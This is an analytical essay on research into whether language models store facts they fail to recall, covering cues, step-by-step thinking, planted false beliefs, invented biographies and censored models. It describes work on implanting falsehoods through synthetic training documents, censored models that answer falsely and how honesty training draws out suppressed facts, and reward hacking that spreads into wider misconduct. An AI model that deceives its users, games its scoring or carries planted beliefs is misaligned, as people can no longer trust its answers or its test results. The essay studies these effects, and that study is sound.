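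In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2 to 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. On the hardest puzzles, people solved only 26% and GPT-4 about 20%, so those results are little help in comparing the two.

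In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models were failing at counting. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position to use a shuffled alphabet, and language models are known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up those positions. It then solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as many as people did, and did equally well with a newly invented alphabet that could not have been in its training text.

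GPT-4's results on ten of the puzzles support the counting explanation. These puzzles required it to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It used code to measure the gap between the letters in only one of them, which was also the only one it got right.

But the two conditions differed in more than the ability to count. GPT-4 could reason step by step when it had code but had to reply with the answer alone when it didn't, and the prompt and temperature also differed. Webb and colleagues did not test step-by-step reasoning without code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from running the code. Even with code, GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles that required replacing the one letter that was out of place in a sequence. In 16 of them, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example, which Webb and colleagues reasonably consider a less serious mistake.

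Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving these puzzles requires seeing which letter comes next in the shuffled alphabet, not knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. They had already tested the models on this, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. If a puzzle took five such steps, and each independently had a 97% chance of success, GPT-4 should have solved about 86% of the simplest puzzles, but it solved 45%. Blaming wrong answers on performance requires a separate measurement like this one, which here counts against that explanation.

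Some performance explanations remain possible. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a solver still has to keep track of how many steps to take, which people can do by looking back at the alphabet. A model that can easily do each step may be unable to do several before it writes its first letter. This explanation differs from the one that the model can't find a letter's position, and it would need a separate test.

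Counting letters also can't explain another failure that Lewis and Mitchell found. In a puzzle with a three-by-three grid of numbers, GPT-4 filled in the missing entry correctly 81% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, at the end of the text. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4's accuracy dropped to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions. The original layout may have made the task easier by letting the model continue the text, in which case the 81% overstated its ability.

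GPT-4 and its predecessors are now well behind the best models, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason at length. Even so, someone could have tested the counting excuse more directly by printing a number beside each letter of the shuffled alphabet and still asking for the answer alone. The numbers would make counting unnecessary without revealing the rule. If accuracy did not rise, Webb and colleagues would have to give up the excuse.

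The test would also need a comparison with the puzzles that don't depend on alphabetical order, such as changing *abbcd* to *abcd* by removing the repeated letter. The numbers should not help with these, so we would subtract any gain on them from the gain on the puzzles that do depend on alphabetical order.

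## Giving the model a cue, a context or time to think

Some help reveals nothing about the answer, such as printing a number beside each letter of a shuffled alphabet used in a puzzle, but most help reveals something. If we ask which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and add that its name starts with P, someone who has never read about those Games can still guess Paris. So we can't tell from a right answer alone whether the help uncovered something the model had stored or supplied something it lacked.

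Suppose a model knows nothing about the Boardwalk but can name 200 British bands of the right period and gives each the same probability. It will guess Oasis one time in 200. If we tell it that the name starts with O, and only four of the 200 names do, it will be right one time in four. If we give it "Oas", it will be right nearly every time. Because a cue can raise accuracy even when the model lacks the fact, recovery rates need the usual comparison with facts the model never learned.

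### Putting a fact back into its text

Calderon and colleagues gave models the text in which they had probably encountered a fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, from a version of Gemma 3 with one billion weights to Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5. According to one article, three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In one task, the model received the article up to the words "along with bassist" and had to continue it. In another, it received the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. A model counted as having *encoded* the fact if more than half of its eight responses were right on either task.

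The researchers counted a model as *knowing* the fact only if it passed four questions without the article. Two asked for the bassist and two for the band, and each pair had one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded more casually. The researchers asked these questions with and without thinking, meaning text that a model writes before its answer. Some models had learned to do this in training, and the researchers prompted the others to do it.

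| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The strongest models have encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall rather than storage now limits how accurately such models answer factual questions.

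They draw a similar conclusion about rare facts, which they identify by how few visits the Wikipedia page gets. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it knew 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a difference of 21 points. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that models fail on rare facts because they never stored them.

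### One task out of two, four questions out of four

The two definitions alone could create much of this gap. If the article made no difference, and a model passed each task and each question independently with probability 0.9, it would pass at least one of two tasks 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time but all four questions only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. This calculation is not in the paper. GPT-5's actual figures, 95% and 62%, are close to these, so the gap is poor evidence that the article helps a model recall anything.

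The same arithmetic affects the comparison of rare and popular facts. If a model passes each test with probability 0.90 for rare facts and 0.96 for popular ones, it will seem to have encoded 99.0% of the rare facts and 99.8% of the popular ones, but to know 66% and 85%. A 6-point difference on each test becomes a difference of less than 1 point in encoding and 19 points in knowledge. The real difference in encoding was larger than that, but we still can't infer from these figures that popularity affects recall much more than storage.

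In practice, successes on different tests are correlated. Some facts are easier than others in every format, a model that never learned a fact will tend to fail every test of it, and two wordings of one question are nearly the same test. If the results always agreed, both definitions would give 90% in the example.

Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both questions asking for the later item in the text (the bassist) for 82.9%, and both asking for the earlier item (the band) for 74%. It would pass all four questions for 61% of the facts if the two directions were independent, and for 74% if it passed the easier direction whenever it passed the harder one. The reported shares imply about 65%, which is closer to independence. GPT-5 fails in the easier direction on only 17% of its encoded facts, but it fails at least one of the four questions on about 35%. Requiring both directions, which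 is a choice about what "know" should mean, accounts for about half of the headline gap.

Some of the paper's analyses avoid the problem because they apply the same rule to both sides of a comparison. The comparison between the two directions requires a model to pass both wordings in each direction, and the difference remains when the researchers include facts that the model had not encoded. The comparison between results with and without thinking is also fair, because it uses the same four questions. However, the last column of the table slightly overstates the benefit of thinking, since it still counts facts that a model knew without thinking but got wrong with it. Changing the pass mark does not remove the problem. Calderon and colleagues found the same overall pattern with marks as high as 99%, but a model still needed one success to count as encoding a fact and four to count as knowing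 it.

A more direct test would ask the same question, such as the one about the bassist, with and without the article. If GPT-5 passed for many more facts with the article than without it, the article would be helping, although some of the help might come from clues.

### What the article gives away

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the article. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro check that the text before the answer allowed only one correct completion, and that common sense was not enough to work it out. But the instructions for this check were fairly lenient. An example they gave of a suitable item was an article about a stadium in Athens that fell out of use in late antiquity and, after a refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of some event. The answer is the first modern Olympics, which many people could guess without having heard of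 the stadium.

The results for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, give a rough idea of how often a model can pass by using the obvious clues. It passed at least one of the tasks for only 14% of the facts, including any that it had stored. But larger models are better at guessing. One of them might know the names of several Glasgow musicians of the 1980s and choose Paterson because he is the only bassist among them.

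Articles about events that took place after the models' training would measure this better. Suppose that GPT-5 could guess the answer in 20% of such articles. If it always passes when it has stored the fact, the share *s* of facts it has really stored satisfies

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.20 = 0.95,

so *s* is about 94%. Even if it could guess half of the answers, *s* would be 90%. A moderate amount of guessing would therefore do little damage to the claim that the best models have stored most of these facts. It matters much more for a smaller model. If Gemma 3 27B could guess 50% of the answers, its 76% would fall to about 53%.

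### Questions in reverse

The difference between the two directions is one of the results that are not artifacts of the definitions. It is a form of the reversal curse from the Oasis example, and all the models except Gemini-2.5-Flash showed it. But when the models chose from four options, nine did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a link from the bassist to the band should fail in either format, so the link must exist and the model must be failing to recall it.

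However, the options let the model work in the direction it can manage, as a list of bands that includes Oasis does. It only has to recall who played bass in Love and Money and in Deacon Blue, so its success does not show that it can name the band when given the bassist.

Reverse questions can also contain extra clues. Many films open at any one festival, so "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has several right answers, and the pipeline adds the director's name to leave only one. With four films to choose from, the director's name alone may be enough to identify the right one. One of the paper's examples asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and offers "Friends Again" as an option. Anyone can rule that option out without knowing the band he formed, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in three. If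 such clues are common, they could explain why the reverse questions became the easier ones. But they can't explain why models did worse on the same questions without the options, since the director's name should have helped there too.

### The first token of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models much less text, but took it from the answer itself. They started a model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue with the most probable token at each step. They compare this to giving someone the first sound of a word that is on the tip of their tongue.

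They tested 16 models, with between 270 million and 72 billion weights, on three sets of English questions. They left one-token answers out of their main results, because the cue would then be the whole answer. Giving a model the first token of the right answer corrected between 22% and 49% of its errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest. It also made some right answers wrong, about 4% of them in Llama-3.1 70B and 37% in the smallest Gemma model.

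Part of the gain clearly comes from the information in the cue. English first tokens averaged three to four characters, and longer ones helped more. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested, although the models' Russian answers were already relatively good without the cue.

Starting the answer in other ways did not help. A random token lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average, and in two Llama models a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference. So a model does not improve just because someone has begun its answer. But these controls do not distinguish knowledge from guessing, because a guessing model would also do better with the right start than with a wrong one.

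Sok and colleagues then asked whether the models could reach the same answers without a cue. They had each model reason through a question 16 times and checked whether at least one answer was right. Llama-3.1 8B passed this test on 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The test differs from Calderon and colleagues' criterion for having encoded a fact, although Sok and colleagues equate the two. Calderon and colleagues leave thinking out of their encoding test so that a model cannot pass by inference or an educated guess. One success in 16 is also easy to get by chance, since a model that guesses correctly 7% of the time will pass 69% of the time. Both the cue and the repeated reasoning probably help more on easy questions, which would make the two sets of corrected errors overlap even if the model had stored none of the answers.

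### Swapping the cues

Their best control gives each model both a right start and a wrong one. Suppose the answer to one question is Paris and the answer to another is London. The model answers each question twice, once starting with "P" and once with "L", so each start is right for one question and wrong for the other. Some starts are easy to continue whatever the question is, as "Leon" is with "ardo", and the swap cancels any advantage this gives.

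The researchers paired questions from the same set with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. They used only questions where the right start was not among the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the model's probability. They then compared starts to which the model had given probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. If the cue only supplies information, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence.

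Lower average entropy of the token probabilities in the continuation counted as higher confidence. The right start had the more confident continuation in 60% of questions for Gemma-3 12B, 64% for Qwen-2.5 7B, 65% for Llama-3.1 70B and 67% for Llama-3.1 8B. A model with no preference would score 50%. Each figure comes from well over a thousand questions, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

These percentages are easy to misread, because a model that recognises nothing still gets half of the questions right. Suppose that a model always prefers the right start when it recognises it, and otherwise chooses at random. If it recognises the right start in a share *x* of the questions, it will prefer that start in

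*x* + (1 − *x*)/2

of them. For this to equal 60%, *x* must be 20%, and for 67% it must be about 33%. So, on these assumptions, which are not in the paper, the models recognised the right start in only 20–33% of the questions. The true share would be higher if a model sometimes recognised the right start but continued the wrong one more confidently.

Models seem to recognise the right start more often when it leads them to the right answer. Sok and colleagues also used the model's confidence to choose between the two continuations. For Llama-3.1 8B, the chosen answers were right for 25.3% of the questions, compared with 30.1% when the model always received the right start. Wrong starts almost never led to right answers, so the model must have selected the right start in about 84% of the cases where that start produced the right answer. For the other models, the figure was 75–83%. By the same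 formula, these models recognised the start in roughly 50–70% of the cases where it worked.

That may give the model too much credit. If a start has one obvious completion that fits the question, the model will tend to be both confident and right even when it is guessing. The model had also already answered some of these questions correctly, using another name for the same thing.

Partial knowledge could also produce a preference for the right start. A model that remembers only that Elsa Lindqvist was born in a Finnish city could continue "Tur" confidently, because Turku is the one Finnish city that fits, and continue the start of a city in another country less confidently. Matching the probabilities of the two starts reduces this problem, but a model can give two starts the same probability and still complete one of them much more confidently. We could check for this by running the control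 on invented novelists whose descriptions contain the same clues. If the preference fell to 50% for them, the case for stored answers would be much stronger.

A model can also recognise the right start to an answer much more easily than it can find one. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, beginning once with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of the questions, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's original answer had begun with the wrong character, it continued from the right character more confidently than from a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than from its own wrong choice only 40% of the time. Whatever the model has stored about the right answer is often too weak to displace the wrong one.

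### Time to think

Giving a model time to think is fairer than giving it a cue, because thinking adds no outside information about the answer. It can still improve a guess. A model that has never read where Oasis first played might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and so guess the Boardwalk.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking helps a model more with facts it has encoded than with facts it has not. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know without thinking, compared with 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. (A caption in the paper gives 5–15%, but the reported shares imply about 19% for GPT-5-mini.) They conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has stored.

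The comparison is not entirely fair, because a fact counts as recovered only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. The model may have missed only one question about a fact it has encoded, but it will probably have missed all four about a fact it can't reproduce even when shown the article. Suppose that thinking corrects each wrong answer with probability 0.5, independently and regardless of what the model has stored. It would then recover 50% of the facts with one wrong answer and 6% of those with four, which is close to the observed difference. Comparing facts with the same number of wrong answers would avoid this problem. The comparison group is also very small for the best models, with about 40 facts for Gemini-3-Pro.

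There is better evidence against another explanation, that thinking merely makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. If so, thinking should raise the chance of at least one right answer in eight but not the chance of seven or eight. In most of the models trained to think, it raised both. In the Gemma models, which thought only because they were prompted to, it made an occasional right answer more likely and consistently right answers less likely. A right answer may therefore be a lucky sample more often when it follows prompted thinking than when it comes from a model trained to think.

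In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with factual questions that need no reasoning. They used three models in which thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights. With thinking on, the models were more likely to give at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, and in one case nearly twice as likely. This result alone could be luck, since a model that is right 2% of the time has an 87% chance of giving at least one right answer in 100 attempts. Thinking helped no more on questions that called for several steps or explicit reasoning than on simple ones, though the number of complex questions was small. This suggests that the models were not mainly working the answers out.

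In one experiment, researchers replaced the text of Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The model might simply work better in its thinking mode, so they also tried the phrase just once. The repeated version did better, which suggests that the extra computation helps. On one set of questions, however, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

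Of all the help given in these studies, this gives away the least, since "Let me think." contains no clue to any answer. The gain fits the idea that a model can fail because it does too little computation before it answers. But more computation can also improve a guess, for example if the model uses it to connect a novelist's name with a country. Repeating the experiment with questions about people who first appeared in print after the model's training would show how much of the gain comes from better guesses.

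The repeated phrase never brought back the full benefit of thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. This restored most of the improvement. Recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. The list could still contain the answer itself, so in some cases the model may only have had to recognise the right name among a few others. Even then, the model itself had produced that name while thinking.

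They report that the models often listed possible answers, which suggests how thinking might help with reverse questions. A model that can recall a band's first venue, but can't name the band when given the venue, could list several Manchester bands and check the first venue of each. This would turn an open question into something like a multiple-choice one. It would also explain why thinking reduced the gap between GPT-5's direct and reverse results from 9 points to 2. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. If it is right, thinking should help most on the reverse questions where the right answer is among the candidates the model writes down.

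A model writes its own clues when it thinks, and false clues can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check the facts in each piece of thinking. When the thinking contained invented facts, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong. A model that fails after thinking may therefore have stored the right answer but been misled by facts it invented.

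The model may also be thinking in the wrong way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that, by default, such models do not reason about factual questions as well as they could, and that further training can improve this. Such training rewards right answers however the model reaches them, so it could teach a model to guess better as well as to recall more. To tell which had happened, we would have to test the model on facts it could not have learned, both before and after the training.

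## Predictions on new questions and on models whose contents are known

Cues, probes and repeated answers can all suggest knowledge that the model doesn't have. We can't learn how often this happens from ordinary errors, because we don't know what the model has stored about those facts. We need a known-answer test, in which we try each method on a model whose contents we already know, usually because someone put them there.

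Two numbers describe the result. The detection rate is the share of stored facts that the method reports as stored. The false-alarm rate is the share of unstored facts that it reports as stored. We need both because a method that reports every fact as stored has a detection rate of 100%.

Suppose a method has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a model has stored the right answer to 10% of the questions it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the right one is stored in 100 cases, and the method reports 90 of them. It also reports 180 of the other 900. When the method reports that a fact is stored, the probability that it really is stored is therefore

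90 / (90 + 180) = 1/3.

Although the likelihood ratio is a respectable 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, most of the positive reports are wrong because so few of the facts are stored. The negative reports are more reliable, since only 10 of the 730 are wrong.

The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the two rates, and it differs between models. If we accept Calderon and colleagues' results and assume that a model has encoded every fact it knows, Gemma 3 1B had encoded about 13% of the facts it did not know, and GPT-5 about 88%. With a starting figure of 88%, the same positive report would raise the probability that the fact is stored to 97%.

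The rates are also uncertain when the trial is small. If the 20% came from four false alarms among 20 facts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The one-third probability in the example could then be as high as 63% or as low as 19%.

### Facts planted in a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods: putting the falsehood in a persuasive prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model further on 40,000 documents that another language model had written as if the falsehood were true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.

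The researchers tested the results in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended indirectly on the falsehood, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the falsehood, and had a second model argue against it. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented the falsehood in the same way as things it had learned ordinarily.

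Training on documents worked best, but the results depended on how plausible the falsehood was. The last column of the table comes from a strict test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the model, then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. They trained each probe on all but one of the subjects, including 20 they had not planted, and tested it on the subject they had left out.

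| Kind of falsehood | Example | When challenged | Could the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
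| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So the same planted fact can pass one test and fail another. Extra thinking did little to dislodge the planted facts in a second model, Qwen3-32B, though Slocum and colleagues tried only about 1,200 tokens of extra thinking.

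The strict probe could detect a falsehood even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference. They planted true facts in the same way to guard against such clues, but they accept that some may have remained.

The prompted models are the most useful for evaluating the tests. Their weights contained nothing about the falsehood, so they had no stored belief in it as defined here. Yet they used it in related tasks, and an ordinary truth probe classified most of the falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false. Both tests therefore wrongly indicated a stored belief. Many of the models abandoned the falsehood only when the researchers challenged them.

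For comparison, the unmodified model often gave answers that fitted the false versions of recent events, because the false versions were less surprising than the real events. A model can therefore pass the behavioural tests on these falsehoods without anyone planting them, and these are also the falsehoods that the strict probe could not detect.

We can't calculate a detection rate from this study, because we know what the researchers put into the training documents but not what the model retained. When a model abandons the inverse cube law, the test may have missed a stored belief, or the training may never have produced one. Slocum and colleagues reasonably use their tests to judge the methods of planting facts, but we can't use the same results to judge the tests without separate evidence that the planting worked.

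Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide a harder case for the same tests. To make Qwen3-8B treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge, they trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in that part of the prompt before each document. When they inserted facts from outside the training set, the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. On questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, it did nearly as well as models trained on documents about one particular fact, except for events after the training data ended. The new facts were only in the prompt, so this was another false positive. Challenging the models' answers again revealed part of the difference, as models trained on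 a single fact defended it more firmly.

Looking inside the model did not reveal the difference. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers while the model answered. When the prompt contained a falsehood, these words surfaced in the original model but hardly at all in the trained one.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded a version of the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. Its scores rose, but the researchers warn that this training makes the scores harder to trust. If a developer trains a model to pass a test, the detection and false-alarm rates from earlier trials no longer apply to it.

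Planted facts, like ordinary stored falsehoods, get into the weights through training on text. But few ordinary falsehoods have thousands of documents that consistently state them and supply their consequences. A model that confuses two bands probably learned the mistake from a few sentences, or from text that never stated it. Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on a single planted fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Such a model might accept a consequence of the planted fact only because it has become too ready to accept things. A method that detects 90% of planted falsehoods may therefore detect a much smaller share of ordinary ones.

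### Invented people

Researchers who train a model from scratch can control all of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person and trained small models, at first only on these biographies. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the second group's biographies but not on any questions about that group.

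When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, a model with 124 million weights learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail over 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second group. It scored 33% on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, so it must have averaged about 5% on the other five details. A larger model and more passes through the text did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the score rose to 96.6%.

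To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the model and used probes to try to predict each detail from the activations at earlier points in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer almost every time from the position just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time from earlier positions. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details, as if it had learned that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works for Meta. When it had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the probes could predict nearly everything as soon as the model had read the person's name.

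Whether the first model had "stored" the employers depends on the definition. It could recite them when given the original text leading up to them, so Calderon and colleagues would count them as encoded. But a stored belief has to shape answers across many contexts, and the model produced these facts in only one. If we call this a retrieval failure, we should not expect a better question to fix it, because even training the model to answer questions did not.

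*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar biographies and measures a model's knowledge by how well it predicts the tokens that state each detail. Allen-Zhu and Li's first model would score almost perfectly on this measure if the test sentences came from its training data. A high score would then be good evidence of memorisation but poor evidence that the model could answer a question.

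This design is much better than planted facts for measuring false alarms. The researchers drew each detail at random, apart from the place of work, which depended on the employer. A name therefore gives no clue to the person's birthplace, and a model that had never read about someone would guess the exact birth date about once in 67,200 attempts. Adding questions about people who appear in no biography would show how often each method attributes knowledge to a model that cannot have it.

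We could extend the design to compare all the explanations of a wrong answer at once. Some people would have one fixed biography, to make retrieval failures likely. Others would have a false birthplace repeated in five different biographies, and a third group would appear only in the questions, so the model would have to guess. A method for detecting stored falsehoods should pick out the second group, and we could measure its false-alarm rate separately for the other two. With a combined rate, we could miss that a method rejects guesses well but mistakes most retrieval failures for stored falsehoods.

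The results may still not fully apply to commercial models. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on the same biographies hundreds of times, and on no other text. They also found that including several varied biographies of *some* people improved the model's answers about people who had only one. In ordinary training text, different writers describe many people in different ways, so total failures like these are probably less common in commercial models. The experiment best represents facts that appear in only one document, or in many copies of it.

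### Models trained to withhold facts

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied suppression in models that researchers did not build for the purpose. These models, from Chinese developers, often refuse or falsely answer questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The researchers argue that models specially trained to conceal something may be a poor guide to natural cases, because the artificial behaviour can be unusually easy to detect.

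They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from another company's model and verified with a third. They offer three kinds of evidence that the Qwen models know more than their answers usually show.

The models sometimes answered correctly, which is hard to attribute to luck when the answer is a detailed account of a historical event. But the researchers favored questions that produced a mix of true and false answers over questions the models always refused, so we can't infer how often suppressed knowledge appears in answers on sensitive subjects in general.

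The models also revealed more after training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model went from mentioning 26% of the facts to 73%. The training data contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so it could not have supplied the answers. We would expect this result if the original training suppressed the facts and the new training weakened that suppression.

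However, some of the gain may come from guessing. One question asks for symbols that people in China use to remember the protests, and the accepted answers include candles. A model that lists many plausible symbols will name some of the right ones, and inventing others won't lower its score for facts mentioned. The usual comparison, here with questions about events after the models' training, would show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

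Finally, when Casademunt and colleagues showed a Qwen model its own answers as if another model had written them, it detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. This is good evidence that the model had access to information that contradicted its answers, but weaker evidence that it knew each missing fact, because a model might recognise the style of an official denial without knowing what happened. The researchers also left out answers on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed, which made the task easier.

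These models are more natural than the ones with planted facts, but we are less sure of what they contain. The researchers inferred what the models knew from their answers, so it would be circular to use that inference to calculate a detection rate for the same kind of evidence. The models' wrong answers also differ from most ordinary errors. Presumably nobody has trained a model to conceal which band first played at the Boardwalk, so a method that recovers suppressed facts may not help when a model gets that question wrong.

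### Writing the forecast before the test

Known-answer tests can show how often a stored falsehood or a guess behaves in a given way, and we can use those rates to predict what a particular model will do on new questions. Suppose a model says that the Smiths played their first gig at the Boardwalk. One person claims that it has stored this falsehood, while a sceptic thinks it is naming a famous Manchester band by default. Before testing the model, the two agree on the forecasts below. The percentages are made up, and the Larkhill Rooms is an invented club.

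| New question | Answer to look for | Probability if the falsehood is stored | Probability if the model is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Smiths play their first gig? | The Boardwalk | 80% | 10% |
| Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk? | No | 70% | 40% |
| Which band played its first gig at the Larkhill Rooms in Manchester? | Any answer except the Smiths | 80% | 30% |
| Who was the singer in the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Morrissey | 80% | 60% |

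If the model gives all four answers, and the results are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 8 × 1.75 × 2.67 × 1.33, or about 50 in favour of the stored falsehood. If it gives none of them, the ratio is about 1/63. If it gives all except the first, the ratio is only about 1.4, so most of the evidence comes from the question about the Smiths' first gig. The question about the singer is nearly useless by itself, although it might look impressive if someone brought it up afterwards.

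The two sides should also agree on what would count against the claim, which might be any ratio below 1/5. The result would then count against it if the model named a different club for the Smiths' first gig and also answered "the Smiths" for the invented club, whatever it said to the other two questions. They should also fix the model version, sampling settings and marking rules, and ask each question in a new conversation.

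The sceptic should write the rival forecast, or at least approve it, because a defender could make any claim look good by comparing it with a forecast of random answers. Where possible, the percentages should come from trials with planted falsehoods and invented clubs. Without such trials, both sides can only assume how a model behaves when it guesses.

A forecast can also be about what a model will learn next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways too, apparently because they associate it with bad conduct. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, so the training seemed to have worked. If they had really absorbed this view, learning to hack should not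 have made them misbehave more widely, but it did, and strongly. A different method, which presented hacking as acceptable during the later training, prevented the problem.

The documents were better at creating new associations than at replacing old ones. This fits the results for planted facts, where the falsehoods that contradicted the most basic knowledge were the least firmly held. But approving of a practice is not quite the same as believing a fact, so we can't assume that planted facts would fail the same test.

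### Forecasts from abilities and demands

The sceptic's rival forecast could be that the model is likely to fail on questions this hard, without any assumption that it guesses. Testing that idea requires a forecast based on difficulty, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) develops one.

Zhou and colleagues gave 15 models 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and rated each question on 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for broad areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A language model did the rating, following written instructions that people can also apply.

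A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each model instead of using this simple comparison. The program predicts success from the 18 ratings and a nineteenth number, which measures how hard the answer is to guess.

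They compared this program with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the question's words. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models. A forecaster that knew only a model's overall accuracy would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
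|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

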